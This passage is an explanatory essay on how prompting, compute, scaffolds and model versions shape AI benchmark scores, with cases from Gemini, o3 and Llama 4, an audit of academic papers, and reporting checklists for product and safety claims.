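Google's comparison took Gemini's score from the bottom row and GPT-4's from the top, a difference of 3.6 points. To separate the effect of the model from that of the method, we can go through GPT-4's score in the bottom row:

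90.0 − 86.4 = (90.0 − 87.3) + (87.3 − 86.4) = 2.7 + 0.9

On this reckoning, the better model accounts for 2.7 points and the better method for 0.9. But we can equally go through Gemini's score in the top row:

90.0 − 86.4 = (83.7 − 86.4) + (90.0 − 83.7) = −2.7 + 6.3

Now Gemini scores 2.7 points lower than GPT-4, and the method accounts for more than the whole lead. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the elaborate method helped Gemini much more than it helped GPT-4. No single number therefore describes how much better one model is than the other.

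The model may have changed too. Google marked the scores from a version with post-training, the later training that prepares a model for users, but did not mark the MMLU score. Pichai and Hassabis also wrote that Google was still refining Gemini Ultra before its general release. Customers would therefore get a somewhat different model, and few would ask it every question 32 times.

Google again compared scores from different methods on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. It claimed a lead of more than 5 points by comparing Gemini's most common answer out of 32, which scored 62.4 percent, with a single answer from GPT-4V, which scored 56.8 percent. With one answer each, Gemini led by 2.6 points.

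Google did not always report its most flattering score. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a little extra training on related web pages raised Gemini's score to 96.0 percent, compared with 92.3 for GPT-4 under a similar prompt. Google judged that result an unreliable measure of ability and instead reported 87.8 percent for Gemini and 95.3 for GPT-4 in its main table.

### When the model changes as well

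When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it reported that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, while existing models solved about 2 percent. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen attributed the result to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power while answering. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested it and got about 10 percent. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's result, but the higher score received most of the attention.

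Some of the 15-point drop may come from configuration. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more compute or different problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* adds that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that FrontierMath had changed in the meantime. Because the model, the configuration and the problems may all have differed, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop.

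Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, make the causes a little easier to separate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports two scores for the December preview of o3: 75.7 percent within the usual compute limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. Only the configuration changed, so the extra compute explains the 11.8-point difference, an average of about 1.6 points per doubling.

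The Decoder reports that the released o3 scored only 41 percent at its low compute setting and 53 percent at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. But the change of model may not explain the whole drop from 76 to 41 percent, because "low" may not mean the same amount of compute for both.

Meta promoted a public leaderboard ranking for its 2025 model Llama 4, but the variant that earned the ranking was not the one it released. Meta admitted this, according to Dataconomy. If Meta made the variant by further training, we could call that training part of the configuration, but customers still couldn't use the result. The ranking was therefore weak evidence of either the typical or the maximal performance of the model they could get.

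By 2026, developers were reporting the settings behind at least some launch scores more clearly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) cite a score of 80.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, averaged over 25 trials at the model's maximum thinking setting. This average doesn't measure typical performance, because many customers would not choose such a demanding setting. To compare it with a rival's score, a reader would also need to know the scaffold and token budget used for each.

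### Three bases for comparison

Epoch AI warns that evaluators make choices at every stage of running a benchmark, which makes any two scores hard to compare. An evaluator can deal with this in one of three ways, depending on the claim being made.

| Basis | Claim it supports | How it can be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration for every model | A beats B under these conditions | The conditions may suit one model better |
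| Best configuration for each, with equal effort | A skilled team can get more from A than from B | The team may know one model better, or "equal" may be badly defined |
| Each product as shipped | Customers get better results from A's product | One product may cost far more to run, or have a better scaffold around a weaker model |

The choice between typical and maximal scores can change which model ranks higher. For example, a hypothetical model B might lead model A by 12 points when the evaluator tests both in plain chat, but trail it by 18 when each gets its best configuration.

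Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent, documented settings. On its collection of unsolved mathematics problems, described in *About FrontierMath* (2026), models can run Python, use a command line and search the web, and can produce up to a million tokens of output per attempt. Consistent settings make it easier to compare models released months apart, because the evaluator hasn't improved the scaffold in between.

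A shared configuration can favor one model. Every row of the MMLU table uses the same method for both models, so Google could have published only the last row without mixing methods. Readers would then not have learned that GPT-4 scored higher in the other three. Evaluators should therefore choose the shared configuration before seeing any scores, or report results for several configurations.

"The same" is also hard to define. A million tokens may cost ten times as much with one model as with another, and one company's "high" reasoning effort may use much more computation than another's. Evaluators who equalize tokens may leave costs unequal, and vice versa, so they should report which one they fixed.

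**Comparing each model in its best configuration** is the right way to test whether a new model would give an attacker more help than the models already available. It also takes the most work, because the evaluator has to search for a good configuration for every model. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b fell short of this because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival models.

Trying more prompts on one model than on another can create a false lead, even when the two are equally accurate. In the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts, luck alone raised the expected best score from 60 percent to about 69. An equally accurate model tested with only two prompts would have an expected best score of about 63 percent. Retesting each model's best prompt on new questions removes this false lead, but the model that was searched longer may still have an advantage because the search found a better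 configuration.

Published comparisons can have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. As Gringras and Salahshoor explain, it uses the highest score a model achieved on each benchmark across different settings. A model tested in more settings has had more chances at a high score.

An evaluator can equalize the hours of work, the money spent or the number of configurations tried, but seldom all three. A team that has spent a year building scaffolds for model A will also get better results from a week with A than from a week with model B. One remedy is to give each model its own team, ideally people who know it well, with the same budget and the same final questions.

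A buyer should compare AI products as shipped, at their default settings and on the same date. The scaffold belongs in this comparison because it is part of what the buyer pays for. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly ten points higher in Claude Code than in a standard scaffold, and a customer who uses Claude Code gets that benefit.

The result doesn't show which underlying model is better, and it can mislead a buyer who ignores price. If one product solves 60 percent of tasks at $2 per attempt and another solves 55 percent at 10 cents, the first costs about $3.33 per solved task and the second about 18 cents. Whether the extra 5 percentage points are worth it depends on how much a failure costs the buyer.

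### Weak tests and claims about "AI"

Companies have a reason to get the best performance they can from their own models. An academic who tests someone else's model may have little money for this, and may finish testing many months before the paper comes out. If the academic reports that "AI" failed at a task, readers may mistake an old model's default score for the best any model can do.

Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how common such claims are. They searched an academic database for papers on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026, and used a language model to screen 112,303 records. It selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law or programming.

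They estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts (plausible range 47 to 58 percent) present their conclusions as applying to AI in general instead of the particular models tested. This wording became more common over time.

The 52.5 percent includes papers that tested strong models thoroughly, so it isn't the share of papers that turned a weak test into a broad claim. A better guide to that is a combined measure, which covers papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning. A paper fails on this measure if three things are true:

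- its best model was at least 12 points behind the best available on the Epoch index, or roughly one generation
- the researchers used a basic setup when a better one existed, or did not report whether the model could reason or use tools
- the abstract draws a general conclusion about AI, and the study has no human comparison

By this standard, 8.9 percent of the papers failed. The figure rises to 36.8 percent if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the last condition.

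Few papers describe the configuration well. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2 percent of abstracts disclose whether it was on. Full texts are a fairer test because abstracts are short, but only 21.2 percent of full texts disclose it. Only 1.2 percent of full texts report every applicable setting that Gringras and Salahshoor looked for.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 index points behind the best available when the researchers ran their tests. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. But only about 18 percent of full texts give the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give a median gap from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

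The audit can't show that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with better models or configurations, and a paper that doesn't mention reasoning may have tested its models with reasoning turned on. Their gap also measures only the choice of model. Since the Epoch index uses each model's best benchmark scores, a paper that tested the leading model with a careless prompt would have a gap of zero.

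General wording can also be correct, since one sound success is enough to show that AI can do a task. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in the strength of the models tested between papers with negative conclusions and those with positive ones.

The figures depend on automated reading of a huge number of papers. To correct for errors, the two researchers labeled a sample themselves and settled their disagreements with the help of a language model, which left 231 papers to check the automated results against. Using only one researcher's labels would have changed the estimate from 52.5 percent to either 50.2 or 58.6 percent, depending on the researcher.

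Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how much weak elicitation might lower a score. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8 percent and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning, until the score is 9.9 percent. But four of the steps also switch to a different model, which is the same problem that complicates the o3 comparison. The step labeled "reasoning", for example, replaces Opus 4.6 with Opus 4. Six of the nine steps are estimates based on related experiments, so the illustration does not measure the effect of configuration alone.

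More precise wording prevents most of the confusion. For example, "AI fails at diagnosis" could become "GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, gave the wrong diagnosis in 40 of 100 written cases." A doctor who reads the longer version can see that a newer model with a search tool might do better.

### Two reporting checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers. It covers the exact model version, how and when the researchers used it, reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs. They treat three items as essential: the exact version, whether reasoning was on, and what kind of claim the paper makes. The claim might be about the most capable AI available, AI in practical use or one class of model, and the model tested has to suit it. They estimate that reporting the three essential items would take about two sentences.

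The checklist is still a proposal. A separate specification for journals instead treats the model version and the date of testing as the essential items. None of the checklist's 13 items covers who uses the model or how often they use each configuration, so a paper could meet all of them without including enough information for readers to judge typical performance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for companies' safety reports. The criteria are for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but much of the standard would work for other risks. It asks companies to describe the adversary they have in mind and say which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. It also asks them to disclose which safeguards were active, how they elicited the model's performance, and what limits they set on time and tokens. If publishing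 a detail could help an attacker, a company can instead give it to an independent body that vouches for it in the report.

STREAM assesses how well an evaluation is reported, not the quality of the evaluation itself. A company could follow it perfectly while describing a poor evaluation, though outsiders would then have a better chance of noticing the flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases. They use the mean to describe a model's typical behavior and the maximum to identify its most concerning output. The mean and the maximum are narrower than typical and maximal performance, because a company can calculate them from repeated runs in one configuration that no customer uses.

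In their made-up example, a model averages 47.3 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and scores 68.8 percent in its best run. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 60 percent, by luck alone. The best run also used a slightly different prompt, and testing whether that prompt brings out more ability would require a rerun on new questions. A lucky answer can still be dangerous if the user can recognize and use it, which is a good reason to report the maximum as well.

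### A short reporting form

Most fields in the form below come from the two checklists. The form also includes the mix of users, for claims about typical performance, and whether the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence that readers will take away |
| Measurand | The exact quantity, including the tasks and what counts as success |
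| Population or adversary | Who uses the model, and how, or whom the safety claim covers |
| Configuration | Model version, date, prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, number of attempts, safeguards and added training |
| Budget | The limits on skill, access and compute in the claim, and in the test if they differ |
| Settings tried | Every configuration tested, including those that did badly |
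| Uncertainty | The score with its margin of error, and the number of tasks and runs |
| Curve | Scores at several budgets, if more compute was still helping |

Suppose, for example, that Model A's tasks are to find security flaws in programs. A software firm wants to know how useful A will be to its staff, and A's developer wants to claim that criminals could not get too much help from it. The scores for the four configurations come from the earlier example and, like the other details, are invented.

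| Field | Product claim | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Staff who use A will get a correct result on about half of these tasks | Criminals without access to A's weights cannot get it to solve 85% of these tasks |
| Measurand | Share of tasks solved at the first attempt, averaged over the firm's use | Highest share solved in any configuration within the budget |
| Population or adversary | The firm's programmers: 50% of use in plain chat, 30% with high reasoning effort, 15% with a code tool, 5% in the full scaffold | Five skilled programmers working for three months |
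| Configuration | Released version of A in the firm's four setups, with safeguards on | Released version of A in the full scaffold with a carefully written prompt; it refused none of the tasks |
| Budget | The limits staff have now | Up to 80 million tokens per task and no fine-tuning; tested only up to 10 million |
| Settings tried | The four setups, which scored 40%, 55%, 62% and 78% | The same four; the full scaffold was best |
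| Uncertainty | 49.7%, plus or minus 3 points, from 400 tasks in each setup | 78%, plus or minus 4 points, from 400 new tasks |
| Curve | Not needed for current use | Still rising: 72% at 2.5 million tokens, 75% at 5 million, 78% at 10 million |

The test supports the product claim as long as staff keep using A in roughly the same way. If they use the full scaffold more, the average will rise, and the firm should update the form.

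The safety claim fails, even though A's score of 78 percent is below 85 percent by more than the margin of error. Each doubling of the token budget added 3 points, and the criminals in the claim can afford three more doublings. If the trend continued, A would reach 87 percent. The score might level off sooner, but the developer has to test A at 80 million tokens to find out. Until then, the developer can say only that A solved 78 percent of the tasks with 10 million tokens and was still improving. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the budget would also have to include fine-tuning. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised A's score to 86 percent, which would refute the claim without any extra tokens.
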